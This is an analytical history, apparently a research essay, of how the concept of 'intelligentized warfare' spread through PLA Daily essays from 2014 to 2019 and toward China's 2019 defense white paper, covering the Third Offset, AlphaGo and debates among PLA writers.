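# How "intelligentized warfare" entered Chinese military writing: PLA Daily, 2014–2019

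## The newspaper, the vocabulary and the idea before 2014

Intelligentized warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is the Chinese military's term for war in which artificial intelligence (AI) is the leading technology. Chinese officers contrast it with informatized warfare (*xinxihua zhanzheng*), in which information networks and information superiority decide the outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, contributors to PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), came to argue that war was moving from informatized to intelligentized, and in July 2019 the phrase appeared in China's defense white paper. Phrases that become common in a newspaper don't always enter official documents, and those that do don't always change how an army plans to fight. The term "informatized warfare" took more than a decade to move from theory to policy.

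### PLA Daily and the weight of a signed essay

PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the PLA's official newspaper, and its website is China Military Online. Besides news, it has theory pages where contributors argue under their own names about strategy, training and future war. Most of them are officers at academies and research institutes. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a Japanese study of this writing by Iida, quotes PLA Daily essays by writers at the National Defense University, the Army Infantry College and the Academy of Military Science. The Academy works directly for the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party and state body that commands the PLA. According to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the Academy is responsible for formulating strategy and doctrine.

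The authors often work close to policymakers, but that does not make their essays policy. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, caution that articles in the newspaper may not represent the official position. Kania makes a related point about the phrase "the PLA", because its leaders do not necessarily share one view of AI and technical officers probably see it differently from commanders.

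*People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a RAND Corporation report by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, describes Chinese military thought as a hierarchy of three tiers, none of which includes newspaper essays. At the top is the Party's military guiding theory. Each supreme leader from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping has added to it, so a leader's speech on military affairs can carry great weight. Next come the military strategic guidelines, in which the CMC tells the PLA what kind of war to prepare for. The lowest tier is operational concepts and doctrine, which the CMC and the Academy of Military Science produce.

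The guidelines are unpublished. Outsiders reconstruct them from speeches, textbooks and the defense white papers of the State Council Information Office, which state official policy but are not orders to the troops. A PLA Daily editorial ranks below all of these but above a signed essay, because the editors write it on behalf of the institution. A signed essay does not commit even its author to a position. Huang (黄), in *中国军事思想中”智能化战争”概念的兴起*, a self-published Chinese paper on the rise of the intelligentized warfare concept, explains the difference by the consequences of being wrong. A scholar can revise or overturn an argument in the next article, whereas the wording of a strategic document has to become a commitment. On this view, the essays are good evidence of what mid-ranking officers and commentators are paying attention to, but poor evidence of what the leadership has decided.

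### Forms of war

Chinese officers divide military history by *zhanzheng xingtai*, or "form of war", the type of warfare characteristic of an era. In an unusually exact definition, a 2019 PLA Daily essay on "war design" describes a form of war as a historical stage of war, marked mainly by the technical character of the principal weapons. In this account, forms differ in their equipment, in how forces are organized and in how commanders use them. A qualitative change in equipment is the decisive sign of a new form, and the changes in organization and operations follow from it. The new form has arrived only when all three have changed, one after another.

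By that test, the writer counted four forms of war up to June 2019: cold-weapon war, with spears and swords; hot-weapon war, with firearms; mechanized war; and informatized war. A new class of weapon meets the test only once armies have also reorganized around it and begun to fight differently.

Hsieh (謝, 2020) reports in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, published in the Taiwanese air force's journal, that most mainland experts divide past warfare into four forms by main weapon, which makes intelligentized warfare the fifth. But the count varies. Li Minghai of the National Defense University, whom Iida quotes, sorts wars by how each era produces its goods and so has only three forms before the intelligentized one. In Li's scheme, agrarian societies with handicrafts fought with cold weapons, industrial societies fought mechanized wars, and the information age has informatized war. The mechanized category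 includes firearms as well as tanks, aircraft and ships.

Both schemes rest on the assumption that technology determines how people fight. Li Shijiang and two co-authors, also quoted by Iida, write that science changes weapons, weapons change military formations, methods and theories, and eventually the form of war changes. Gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, and the steam engine opened the way to mechanized war. Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, traces the PLA maxim that "technology determines tactics" to the Marxist theorist Friedrich Engels.

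A writer who accepts the maxim needs only to show that a new technology is important enough to conclude that a new form of war is coming. This helps explain why PLA theorists so readily predict new forms of war. But Chinese military thought has also included competing views. Thomas cites a 2002 article by the strategist Li Bingyan, who complained that Chinese strategists had treated war as a battle of wits and neglected science and technology. Li wanted to combine the old stratagems with modern weapons. Mao held that the outcome of a war depends on military, economic, political and natural conditions and on the skill of those directing it, which makes technology one factor among several.

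The classification matters outside the journals because PLA strategy depends on it. A 2019 commentary from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, describes how the PLA has adapted its strategy to its own circumstances and its reading of the current form of war. Under Mao, the strategy was to lure a stronger enemy deep into Chinese territory, and under Deng Xiaoping it was to defend the country beyond its borders. Burke and colleagues likewise find that the high command's understanding of the form of war influences the strategic guidelines. If the leadership accepts that the form of war has changed, the guidelines should eventually change too.

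### How informatized warfare became policy

The shock of the 1991 Gulf War led to the earlier term. Huang recounts that a coalition with an advantage in information took 42 days to destroy an Iraqi force that resembled the PLA in size and equipment. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, and his strategists concluded that networked precision strikes amounted to a revolution in military affairs. According to Burke and colleagues, Jiang and his strategists judged China ill-prepared for such strikes in a conflict with the United States over Taiwan.

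The 1993 guidelines accordingly required the PLA to prepare for "local wars under modern, high-tech conditions". "Local" meant limited wars on China's periphery rather than the all-out invasion Mao had expected. One principle of the period was "three attacks, three defenses", which meant attacking stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and helicopters, and defending against precision strikes, electronic warfare and reconnaissance. Huang adds that the drafters argued over whether "high-tech" was too ambitious given the PLA's equipment, and that Jiang's approval ended the argument.

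The official phrase in 1993 was still "high-tech", and theorists shifted the focus to information. In the spring of 1995 Chang (1995), in *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, wrote in the journal China Military Science that electronic information technology was the central technology of a new military revolution. That June PLA Daily ran two articles on information warfare by Senior Colonel Wang Baocun and Li Fei of the Academy of Military Science. Wang and Li (1995), in *Information Warfare*, acknowledged that no country's military officials had yet defined the subject authoritatively, and worked from foreign definitions, including one by a former president of the US National Defense University. The later debate followed the same pattern, with researchers at an official institute using American sources to write in the army's newspaper about a term their own leadership had not adopted.

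Adoption came in stages, and historians of the guidelines disagree on the date. Burke and colleagues write that Jiang changed "high-tech" to "informatized" conditions in 1999, and that his successor, Hu Jintao, promulgated the principles for "local wars under informatized conditions" in 2004. *China's Emerging National Defense Strategy* (You, 2004) dates the substantial revision to 2002. The guidelines are unpublished, so one author may be dating a speech and another a formal decision. The idea also entered Jiang's own theory. *The Dragon's Quantum Leap* (Thomas, 2009) quotes a Chinese passage that puts rapid informatization at the core of his thinking on modernizing the armed forces.

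The journals' vocabulary changed more slowly than these dates suggest. Thomas counted 21 articles on high-tech warfare in *China Military Science* between 1999 and 2003, compared with three on active defense, the PLA's long-standing strategy, and one on Mao's people's war. The 2001 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the Academy of Military Science's main textbook on the subject, still ended with "high-tech local war". The 2004 defense white paper publicly marked the change by giving the PLA the objective of winning local wars "under the conditions of informatization". This was nine years after Wang and Li's articles and thirteen after the Gulf War.

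In 2013 the Academy issued a new edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* with a more general theory. It named matter, energy and information as the three elements of war. In Iida's summary, mechanized armies had won by using matter and energy to destroy the enemy's people and equipment, but advances in computing and communications had made information critical to victory. In informatized war, a force would therefore use its information capabilities to conduct efficient joint operations, and might paralyze the enemy's chain of command by non-physical means such as cyberattacks. Burke and colleagues quote a passage that describes computer networks as the "nerve centers" of modern forces, linking separate units and activities into one whole, and as a decisive factor in the transition to informatized war.

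The textbook gave AI no separate place among its three elements. Because it already treated information as the decisive element, later writers could see AI as either something new or simply a better way of processing information.

The 2015 defense white paper changed the official wording again, dropping "under conditions of" and referring to "informatized local wars". Burke and colleagues read this as a change of substance, from treating information as a condition to cope with to treating it as the central instrument for fighting a war. The PLA was thus still working out what informatized warfare required of it when writers took up intelligentized warfare in the mid-2010s. Kania also notes that the PLA had struggled to mechanize and informatize during the previous technological revolution, and feared that another "generational gap" would open with the US military.

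A term can be common in the journals and never reach the guidelines. Huang argues that theorists were two to six years ahead of the guidelines in each major revision, but looking only at revisions leaves out the ideas that were never adopted. Huang's own counterexample is "unrestricted warfare", the title concept of a 1999 book by the officers Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui. The concept attracted wide attention but never entered the strategic documents.

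### The word *zhinenghua* and a book of 2004

*Zhineng* means "intelligence", and the suffix *-hua* turns a word into a process, roughly like "-ize" in English. *Zhinenghua* therefore means making something intelligent. Kania chose "intelligentization", partly because China Military Science had used it in English and partly to keep the parallel with "informatization" (*xinxihua*). Pollpeter and Kerrigan prefer "intelligent warfare", which reads better but hides the parallel. Kania acknowledges that "smart" would also be a correct translation. The Chinese word also serves as an adjective for anything from an autonomous drone to a smart device.

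This everyday sense makes first uses hard to date. An undated Taiwanese article on high-tech weapons, Hsieh Tai-hsi's (謝) *高科技武器對現代戰爭影響與發展趨勢*, describes weapons as becoming more *zhinenghua*, leaner and more closely integrated into systems. It lists AI separately, under another word, alongside stealth and directed-energy weapons. A keyword search would find this article, although it doesn't present a theory of intelligentized war. Huang's count of PLA Daily articles has a similar weakness. Its search for informatized war used the exact phrase, while its search for intelligentized war accepted any paragraph containing both *zhinenghua* and "war", which would include one about smart munitions.

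The opening sentence of Iida's English paper contains a misprint. It says that the Chinese perceived future wars as "informatized warfare" from the early 2010s, but it gives the characters for *intelligentized* warfare, 智能化战争, beside the English term. The correct characters, 信息化战争, appear a little later, and the Japanese original, 飯田 (2020), *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, uses the right term from the start. Anyone relying on the characters in the English paper's opening sentence would date the vigorous debate on intelligentized warfare several years too early.

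The idea did have a precursor, however, in the work of Pang Hongliang, a National Defense University professor whose essay appeared in PLA Daily in January 2016. Kania mentions in an endnote that Pang had written on the subject since at least the early 2000s and had published a book about it then. According to an author biography reproduced in *智能化戦争*, a page of online reading notes by the Japanese reader nishio, Pang, a senior colonel with a doctorate in strategy, published an academic book called *Zhinenghua zhanzheng* ("Intelligentized War") in 2004. One line in a biography is thin evidence, but it fits Kania's endnote.

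Neither source describes what Pang argued in 2004. The arguments in nishio's notes come from a later book by Pang with a similar title. Takagi's *New Tech, New Concepts* dates that book's Japanese edition to May 2021. In the book, Pang expects future wars to be contests between algorithms more than between the power of weapons, and expects unmanned systems to prevent most casualties on the side that has them. The book uses the 2011 killing of Osama bin Laden as an example, so it cannot be used as a guide to Pang's thinking in 2004.

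The title alone shows that the compound *zhinenghua zhanzheng* was in print about a decade before the run of essays in PLA Daily, in the same year that, by RAND's dating, informatized conditions entered the guidelines. The word alone does not show whether Pang already meant war led by artificial intelligence or war with smart weapons.

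## 2014 to 2016: the first essays, the Third Offset and AlphaGo

At the end of August 2014 Xi Jinping, who chairs the CMC, called on the armed forces to "vigorously advance military innovation". Kania reports that Xi wanted constant innovation in both military theory and technology, and wanted the PLA to close the gap with the United States as fast as possible. Officers who wrote theory could take this as an invitation, but Xi had not told them what to write about. As late as November 2017 Kania saw no formal PLA strategy for AI beyond this general emphasis on innovation.

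### The Third Offset

Eleven weeks later, on 15 November 2014, US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel gave Chinese military writers a subject when he announced the Third Offset Strategy, a program to keep the American military lead through new technology. An "offset" is a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's other strengths, as nuclear weapons did for the United States in the 1950s and precision weapons and stealth did from the 1970s. *America's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), a paper that Taiwan's army journal ran in translation, quotes Hagel's reason for the program, that the Pentagon "no longer holds exclusive access" to some of the most advanced technology. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, describes the strategy as largely a bet on autonomy and AI, and doubts that the United States can keep an advantage in either.

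PLA researchers followed the program closely. According to Kania, they feared a "technological surprise attack" if their own forces fell behind, and they borrowed much of their vocabulary from American writing, often without defining it clearly. They borrowed, for example, the distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and keeps the final say. PLA officers also expected roughly the same uses as Americans did: unmanned weapons, decision aids for commanders, and ways to extend soldiers' stamina, skill and intellect.

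Chinese readers could see the program as encouraging as well as threatening. If the Pentagon had lost exclusive control of the key technologies, a country with strong AI companies had a chance to compete. Kania thinks that by 2017 China saw itself as close to catching up with the United States in AI, whereas in the 1990s it had not been close to matching American precision weapons and networks.

Other foreign programs mattered besides the Third Offset. *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* (Yatsuzuka, 2019), a commentary for the Japanese institute NIDS, compares the wording of successive white papers. The Japanese original, *中国の国防白書 2019 と智能化戦争*, also cites a later PLA Daily commentary that began its account with an American robotics roadmap of 2013 and a Russian military robotics program of 2014. Yatsuzuka regards China as following a trend set by the United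 States and Russia.

### The 2015 white paper and Wang Kebin's three stages

Official language hardly changed in these years. The defense white paper of May 2015 described the form of war as "accelerating its evolution to informationization" (as translated in the English version of Yatsuzuka's commentary) and named no form beyond that. It used the word *zhinenghua* only to describe weapons, alongside words for stealthy and unmanned, and the official translators translated it as "smart".

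In the second issue of *China Military Science* for 2015, Major General Wang Kebin divided China's "information revolution" into three stages: digitalization, networkization and intelligentization. Wang headed the Informatization Department of the General Staff Department, which the PLA later abolished in its reforms. *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (Kania, 2017), an article in the online journal The Strategy Bridge, took its Chinese title from these three stages.

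In Kania's account, the PLA first put information technology into individual platforms and systems. It then began to connect them, especially those for command, communications and surveillance, and hoped eventually to fuse sensors across all the services. This gave commanders more data than their staffs could use. In the last stage, AI would process the data at machine speed, so that commanders would understand the battlefield better and decide faster.

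Wang's scheme leaves open whether intelligentization starts a new era or completes the old one. All three stages belong to the information revolution, and the title of Wang's article refers to strengthening the military through informatization. On that reading, AI is the last step in a program the PLA already had, a view to be expected from the head of the Informatization Department. Kania describes intelligentized warfare as a stage "beyond informatization" in one place and intelligentization as a new stage of the informatization revolution in another. Huang thinks the search for a first use matters less than how theorists fitted the word into an established story, and Wang's article is a good example of how they did so.

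*China Military Science* is a journal of the Academy of Military Science, read mostly by specialists. No PLA Daily essay from 2014 or 2015 is known to announce intelligentized warfare or describe the shift to it from informatized war, though some may exist, since Huang places the concept at the margins of Chinese military discussion as early as 2013. The only known evidence from the sixteen months between Xi's call for innovation and the end of 2015 is the policy background and one journal article.

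### Pang Hongliang's essay of January 2016

The earliest known essay in PLA Daily appeared on 28 January 2016 under a headline that translates as "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". Its author, Pang Hongliang, had used "Intelligentized War" as a book title in 2004. The defense ministry also posted the essay in the weapons and equipment section of its website, which gave it a wider official outlet but did not make it policy.

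The essay's connection with the Third Offset is better documented than anything else about it. Kania cites the essay as evidence that close study of American defense programs had influenced the PLA's first ideas about AI in war. By then the PLA had more to study than Hagel's announcement. In November 2015, less than twelve weeks before the essay appeared, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work had presented teams of humans and machines as the future of defense technology. Americans called this the "centaur" model, after the half-human, half-horse creature, because it combines a machine's speed with a person's judgment.

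Kania cites Pang only in an endnote and does not set out Pang's evidence or say how soon Pang expected the change. In the headline, Pang wrote only of the dawn of a *junshi geming*, a "military revolution", which is a process of change, and did not say that a new form of war had arrived. Still, the headline went further than Wang's scheme in one respect, because it treated intelligentization as a revolution of its own.

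### AlphaGo and the generals

Six weeks after Pang's essay, AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one in Seoul. Go, or *weiqi*, is a game of Chinese origin in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. *奇点降临* (2016) ("The Singularity Arrives"), an article in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, reports that the Chinese champions Nie Weiping and Ke Jie had both publicly predicted an easy win for Lee, and that Lee had said losing even one game would be a failure.

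Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, explains that the program used one kind of neural network to choose moves and another to judge positions. DeepMind trained them on games by human experts and then had the program improve by playing against itself. It found tactics that human players had not discovered or anticipated. This troubled military readers more than fast arithmetic did, because commanders, like Go players, regard choosing a plan as a matter of experience and intuition.

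The PLA reacted quickly. On 2 April 2016, less than three weeks after the final game, *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and "the intelligentization of military command and decision-making". Kania counts the workshop among several high-level meetings on the subject. A Chinese commentary that Kania quotes compared the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy.

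The PLA's interest in machines that advise commanders predates AlphaGo. Chinese researchers had been applying expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists, to military problems since the late 1980s. In December 2015 the *People's Daily* profiled Liu Zhong of the National University of Defense Technology for his work on an "external brain" for command and control. PLA writers had also studied Deep Green, a 2000s project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its designers wanted a program that would generate possible courses of action, compare them and predict their results during a battle.

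The match changed how seriously senior officers took the idea. In July 2016 Major General Hu Xiaofeng, the chief engineer of China's military war-gaming program, lectured on the difficulty of making command information systems intelligent, and discussed Deep Green at length. In August the CMC's Joint Staff Department wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, of the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support. Because the article came from a department of the high command, it carried more weight than any signed essay. But a visit by Xi to the joint operations command center had prompted it, and the department was discussing how to build a joint command system. The department did not announce a new form of war, and AlphaGo may have had little to do with the article.

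The dates of the sources are another reason for caution about the match's influence. Officers clearly discussed AlphaGo within weeks, but the stronger claim about what it had proved came later. In the Strategy Bridge article, Kania writes that AlphaGo's success counted as a turning point because it showed that AI could handle analysis as complex as that needed in war. She cites an article by Yuan Yi from January 2017, ten months after the match.

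### Chen Hanghui's "singularity"

On 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, China Military Online published "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Kania cites this article for the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human thought can no longer keep pace with combat.

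The reasoning uses the OODA loop, American colonel John Boyd's model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, then repeats the cycle. A side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has finished reacting. If AI speeds up each step, both sides have reason to use it, and the pace rises until a human who must approve each decision slows the whole force down. Commanders then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In the version Kania describes, intelligent machines eventually do most of the fighting while humans plan, administer and command.

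This is a narrower idea than the singularity discussed in debates about general AI. *奇点降临* gives two meanings of that term: the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence across the board, and the moment when a program can produce a better program than itself. Chen's version requires only machines that are good enough at military tasks and much faster than people. American writers use the word similarly. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre applies "singularity" to a war in which humans cannot keep up with tactics driven by AI.

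The idea became well known abroad, partly because Kania used "Battlefield Singularity" as the title of a report, but its base of support in 2016 was small. The Strategy Bridge article attributes it to "certain PLA thinkers" but cites only Chen, an author at an army college with no responsibility for doctrine. Kania adds that there was probably no consensus in the PLA about taking humans out of the loop.

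The AlphaGo match is also weak evidence for the singularity, because the case for the singularity depends on speed. Lee and AlphaGo each had two hours of thinking time per game before the short countdown periods began, so AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, not by rushing its opponent. An essay in PLA Daily (2021) gave the length of the OODA cycle as about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. For the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh it gave almost no delay, but that entry refers to drones that both find and strike their targets. Finding and hitting a target quickly is a different task from deciding where an army should attack. Chen's point is strong for air and missile defense, where seconds count and machines already do much of the work. It is much less clear that a campaign plan has to be ready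 in seconds.

The PLA's senior commanders are reluctant to delegate, and some use modern communications to direct units several levels below them. Kania suggests that AI could appeal to such commanders as a way to bypass subordinates they do not trust. But the same reluctance could make them unwilling to hand decisions to a machine, particularly in an army that answers to the Party. A 2020 essay in PLA Daily warned that shorter decision times would tempt each side to strike first.

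### How far Go resembles war

Go suits a learning program unusually well. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, players move one at a time, and the winner is clear at the end. A computer can therefore reproduce the game exactly. This made self-play very useful to AlphaGo, because every practice game was real Go and the program could play as many as its makers' computing power allowed.

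A commander has none of these advantages. Enemy forces are hidden, some of what the commander sees is deliberate deception, and both sides act at once. The definition of victory is partly political and can change during the war. Above all, nobody has an exact simulator of war. A program that practiced in an imperfect one might learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and its victories there would be weak evidence that it could win a real battle.

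Hidden information alone proved a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. Within a year of the Seoul match, programs were beating professional players at poker, in which opponents conceal their cards. War's lack of fixed rules is harder to overcome. Lee Sedol could not corrupt AlphaGo's training or show it a false board, but in war, as the 2020 PLA Daily essay points out, each side tries to break into and sabotage the other's systems. The essay adds that algorithms built on large amounts of data remain vulnerable to poisoned data.

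In 2016, *奇点降临* reported that most scientists were relaxed about the singularity because AI had overtaken humans only in a few fields with clear goals and rules, while everyday human judgment relied on intuition. The article disagreed, arguing that a program that learns can keep improving without its makers' help, and called AlphaGo a new species. This argument addresses how good a program can become at a task, but not whether anyone can specify the task of winning a war clearly enough for a program to practice it.

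PLA researchers turned to war games, which are closer to war than Go is but still follow rules written by their designers. In September 2017, at a forum at the National Defense University's Joint Operations Academy, an AI system called Prophet 1.0 beat human teams by seven games to one. In *Learning Without Fighting*, a 2019 China Brief article, Kania describes AlphaGo as an inspiration for this work but expects the move from such games to the battlefield to be difficult because real combat is far more complex.

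### When did the term first appear?

Researchers give three different dates for the arrival of intelligentized warfare in Chinese writing. Yatsuzuka dates it to around 2017, Huang finds it at the margins from 2013, and Kania's sources show it in PLA Daily by January 2016.

Most of the difference comes from what each counts. Yatsuzuka counts the full term *zhinenghua zhanzheng* in papers and newspapers. Huang's newspaper search requires only that the two words appear in the same paragraph, so it picks up earlier and looser uses. Kania tracks the idea regardless of wording.

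The headlines of 2015 and 2016 fit this explanation. Pang's headline refers to an intelligentized military revolution, the workshop's to intelligentized command and decision-making, and Hu's to intelligentized command information systems. Chen's uses "artificial intelligence" and not *zhinenghua*. None of the four contains the full expression "intelligentized warfare", though the articles themselves may well contain it.

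Yatsuzuka's date is therefore too late for the idea and, given Pang's 2004 book, for the phrase's first appearance in print. It is more plausible as the date when the phrase became a headline term. On 23 January 2017 Li Daguang published an article headlined "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare", which Kania also cites.

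## 2017: Liu Guozhi and the Party Congress

On 20 January 2017, Yang Xueshan, a former deputy head of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published the essay "Intelligentization is the Core of Informatization" in PLA Daily. Three days later the newspaper ran "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare". Wang Kebin's three stages had left open whether intelligentization completes the informatization program or begins a new era, and the two headlines imply different answers.

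Kania considers Yang's essay a reasonably authoritative account of how the two processes relate. However, Yang was a civilian from a ministry responsible for information technology, and the essay's conclusion suits that career, as Wang's conclusion suited Wang's.

The authorship of the second essay is less certain. In one endnote, Kania credits the PLA Daily text to Zhu Qichao, Wang Jingling and Li Daguang. In another, she credits Xinhua's copy, which has the same headline and date, to Li Daguang alone, a National Defense University professor known for books on space warfare. The three-name byline is more likely to be right, because an editor who reposts an article may drop names but has little reason to invent them. Zhu had also written about the subject that June. In a China Daily column, *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, Zhu (2017) took AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese champion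 Ke Jie as a sign that AI would be central to the next technological revolution, and asked what dangers its misuse in defense might bring.

Kania draws on the January essay for the idea that data is the strategic resource of the information age and becomes more valuable as AI gets better at mining it. The three writers were therefore still partly describing the information age, although their headline was about intelligentized warfare. On 16 February, Chen Yufei and Xia Wenjun published "Intelligentized Warfare Quietly Strikes", the second PLA Daily headline within four weeks to use the full term.

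### Liu Guozhi's remarks of March 2017

All these writers were academics, researchers or retired officials, but Liu Guozhi was a serving lieutenant general who directed the CMC Science and Technology Commission, an organ of the high command. Kania says the commission shared leadership of the PLA's research agenda with a new CMC committee on military research, and roughly compares their intended role to DARPA's. The commission also worked on "military-civil fusion", the national policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between the armed forces and civilian industry. In August 2017 it issued a five-year plan on the subject with the Ministry of Science and Technology.

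In March Liu was a delegate to the annual session of the National People's Congress, the state legislature, which is separate from the Party Congress that met in October. Premier Li Keqiang's government work report, delivered on 5 March, was the first to mention AI. Two days later China Military Online published Liu's remarks under the headline "Artificial Intelligence Will Accelerate the Process of Military Transformation".

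Liu said that the world was on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution and was "entering the era of intelligentization". He expected AI to change how the PLA organizes its units, how it fights, what equipment it uses and how it generates combat power, meaning how it turns people, weapons and training into fighting ability. The result would be a profound military revolution. (Kania's translation has "programming" for the first of these. Liu probably meant the composition of units, since the Chinese words for "composition" and "programming" are both pronounced *biancheng*.)

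According to the 2019 essay on war design, equipment, organization and operations must all change before a new form of war has arrived. Liu said all three would change, so by the PLA's own test he was predicting a new form of war, though he spoke of an "era" and a "revolution".

Liu also called human-machine hybrid intelligence the highest form of future intelligence. This is quite different from Chen Hanghui's singularity, in which machines do most of the fighting because people are too slow. But "hybrid" could describe an officer who picks from a list of plans drawn up by a program, or one who watches a swarm of drones and can only call it off. Kania lists "hybrid" with "coordination" and "fusion" among the terms PLA writers do not clearly define.

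The best-known line was a warning: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In the sentence before it, Liu urged the PLA to seize the chance for *wandao chaoche*, or overtaking on the bend. Kania translates this as "change paradigms" in the main text and explains the driving image only in a footnote, so readers of the English can easily miss that Liu was already using it in March.

Liu used the image again in October. On the 22nd, four days after Xi Jinping opened the Party Congress, CCTV News, part of China's state broadcaster, carried Liu's remarks under a headline that called developing military intelligentization a strategic opportunity for the PLA to overtake on the bend.

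It is doubtful whether either set of remarks appeared in the printed newspaper. China Military Online reproduces the printed pages in a separate section, which is where the PLA Daily page on war design comes from. Kania's links for Yang's essay and for a skeptical one that September lead to that section, so both were almost certainly in print. Her link for Liu's March remarks leads to a special-topics page, and the October remarks are known from CCTV and a copy on the news portal Sina. This does not rule out a printed version, because Kania credits other articles to PLA Daily whose links also lead elsewhere. But the most quoted Chinese statement of 2017 on intelligentization cannot safely be counted as a PLA Daily text.

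### Overtaking on the bend

The image comes from driving. On a straight road the faster car stays in front, but at a bend a driver who is behind can take the inside line and come out ahead. Before Liu used the image, it appeared in a PLA Daily headline of 30 June 2016 on how to overtake on the bend in defense science and technology.

Trying to overtake the United States in the same technology was a departure for the PLA. Since the 1990s, China had put much of its effort into what Jiang Zemin called the weapons an enemy fears most, which were meant to exploit weak points in American networks, a strategy for the weaker side. Overtaking appeals to a latecomer because it seems to make the missed stages matter less.

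The argument requires the new technology to reduce the value of what the leader already owns, which AI does only in part. A program that advises commanders needs sensors to supply data, networks to carry it and common standards so that one service can understand another's data. These are the products of informatization. Li Guojie (2017), a computer scientist, made the general point in *重视大数据与人工智能的基本理论和基础设施*, a set of slides for a big-data conference that September. Li counted only three ages of civilization, the agricultural, the industrial and the information age, and treated AI as a new stage of the last. Li warned that intelligentization is empty talk if digitization and networking are not done well. Li was discussing the economy, but the objection applies at least as strongly to an army that was still struggling to connect its services.

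Liu's argument is stronger for drone swarms than for command systems, although much of the PLA's interest in AI was in command. Kania suggests that the PLA might use swarms to saturate the defenses of American aircraft carriers. If large numbers of cheap drones can overwhelm those defenses, decades of investment in carriers do less to protect the American lead than they used to.

The latecomer must also be strong in the new field, and the evidence from 2017 was mixed. By Kania's figures, China had published more papers on deep learning than the United States since 2014 and ranked second in AI patent applications. But China had only about 50,000 filled AI positions against 850,000 in the United States, according to a LinkedIn count, and it lagged in AI chips. Forecasters expected China to hold 30 percent of the world's data by 2030, but a program can learn little about American submarines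 from pictures of faces and records of purchases. Kania thinks the PLA might struggle to collect and share data on its own forces and its rivals', and it had no recent combat to learn from.

Finally, the leader has to be slow or mistaken. Hagel had announced the Third Offset more than two years before Liu spoke, so the Pentagon was already preparing for the same change. Liu's warning about disruption also applied to the United States, and American officials had reached much the same conclusion before him. Kania does suggest that legal and ethical caution about letting machines use force could slow the US military.

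Kania recalls that Soviet theorists were the first to see how information technology would transform war, and devised the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which joins sensors to long-range weapons, but the United States had better technology and gained the advantage. In 2017 China was in a better position than the Soviet Union had been because it had strong technology companies of its own, but the PLA still had to put their work to military use. Private firms had often found it hard to meet military standards, and the PLA tended to buy from the state defense industry.

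Liu's argument supports investing in AI, but it does not reliably predict who will lead. In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, a study for a Taiwanese defense institute, Chai and Hsieh (2024) agree that intelligentization opened a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the gap. But they judge that China still trailed the United States in military AI seven years after Liu's remarks and could not reverse this in the short term, partly because of American technology restrictions. They expect the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular areas of combat and finding new tactics for existing equipment.

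### The doubters

PLA Daily also printed more cautious headlines. On 8 June 2017 Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao asked "Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Commanders?" Chen, who also co-wrote "Intelligentized Warfare Quietly Strikes", already believed that the new kind of war was on its way. Yuan Yi of the Academy of Military Science had asked in January whether AI would command future wars.

Their commentary, quoted by Kania, likened the Go board to a battlefield. If the two tasks are alike, a program that beats the best Go players should in time outdo the best generals.

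One obstacle to such a program in China is political. Kania notes that the PLA, as the Party's army, could resist any system that seemed to threaten the Party's authority. That summer the internet company Tencent shut down two chatbots, one of them built by Microsoft, after they criticized the Party as corrupt and incompetent. The episode showed that the makers of a learning system cannot fully predict its output, which is a serious objection to giving such a system command of troops.

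The clearest call for restraint was Li Renbo and Huang Jin's "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence", published on 29 September. In Kania's summary, they argued that AI is not "all powerful" and that the PLA should stay clearheaded and choose a few applications according to real military needs. Kania also saw a tendency toward "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in PLA writing on AI. Li and Huang's advice is a useful check on the image of the bend, because a list of military needs gives planners grounds for turning down projects they might otherwise fund for fear of missing an opportunity.

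Li Renbo did support using AI. In July he and Tian Qiong had recommended it for small, scattered units, where Kania reports it might help with tasks ranging from missions to ideological work and psychological counseling. The writers of 2017 agreed that the PLA should use AI but disagreed about how much it could do and how fast to adopt it. Liu's preference for hybrid intelligence puts him closer to the doubters than his slogan about disruption suggests. This strand of writing continued after the Party Congress. Hsieh's 2020 article cites a piece that Zhang Fengpo published on 29 November 2017. Its title says that military intelligence must give prominence to the role of people.

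### The July plan and Xi's October report

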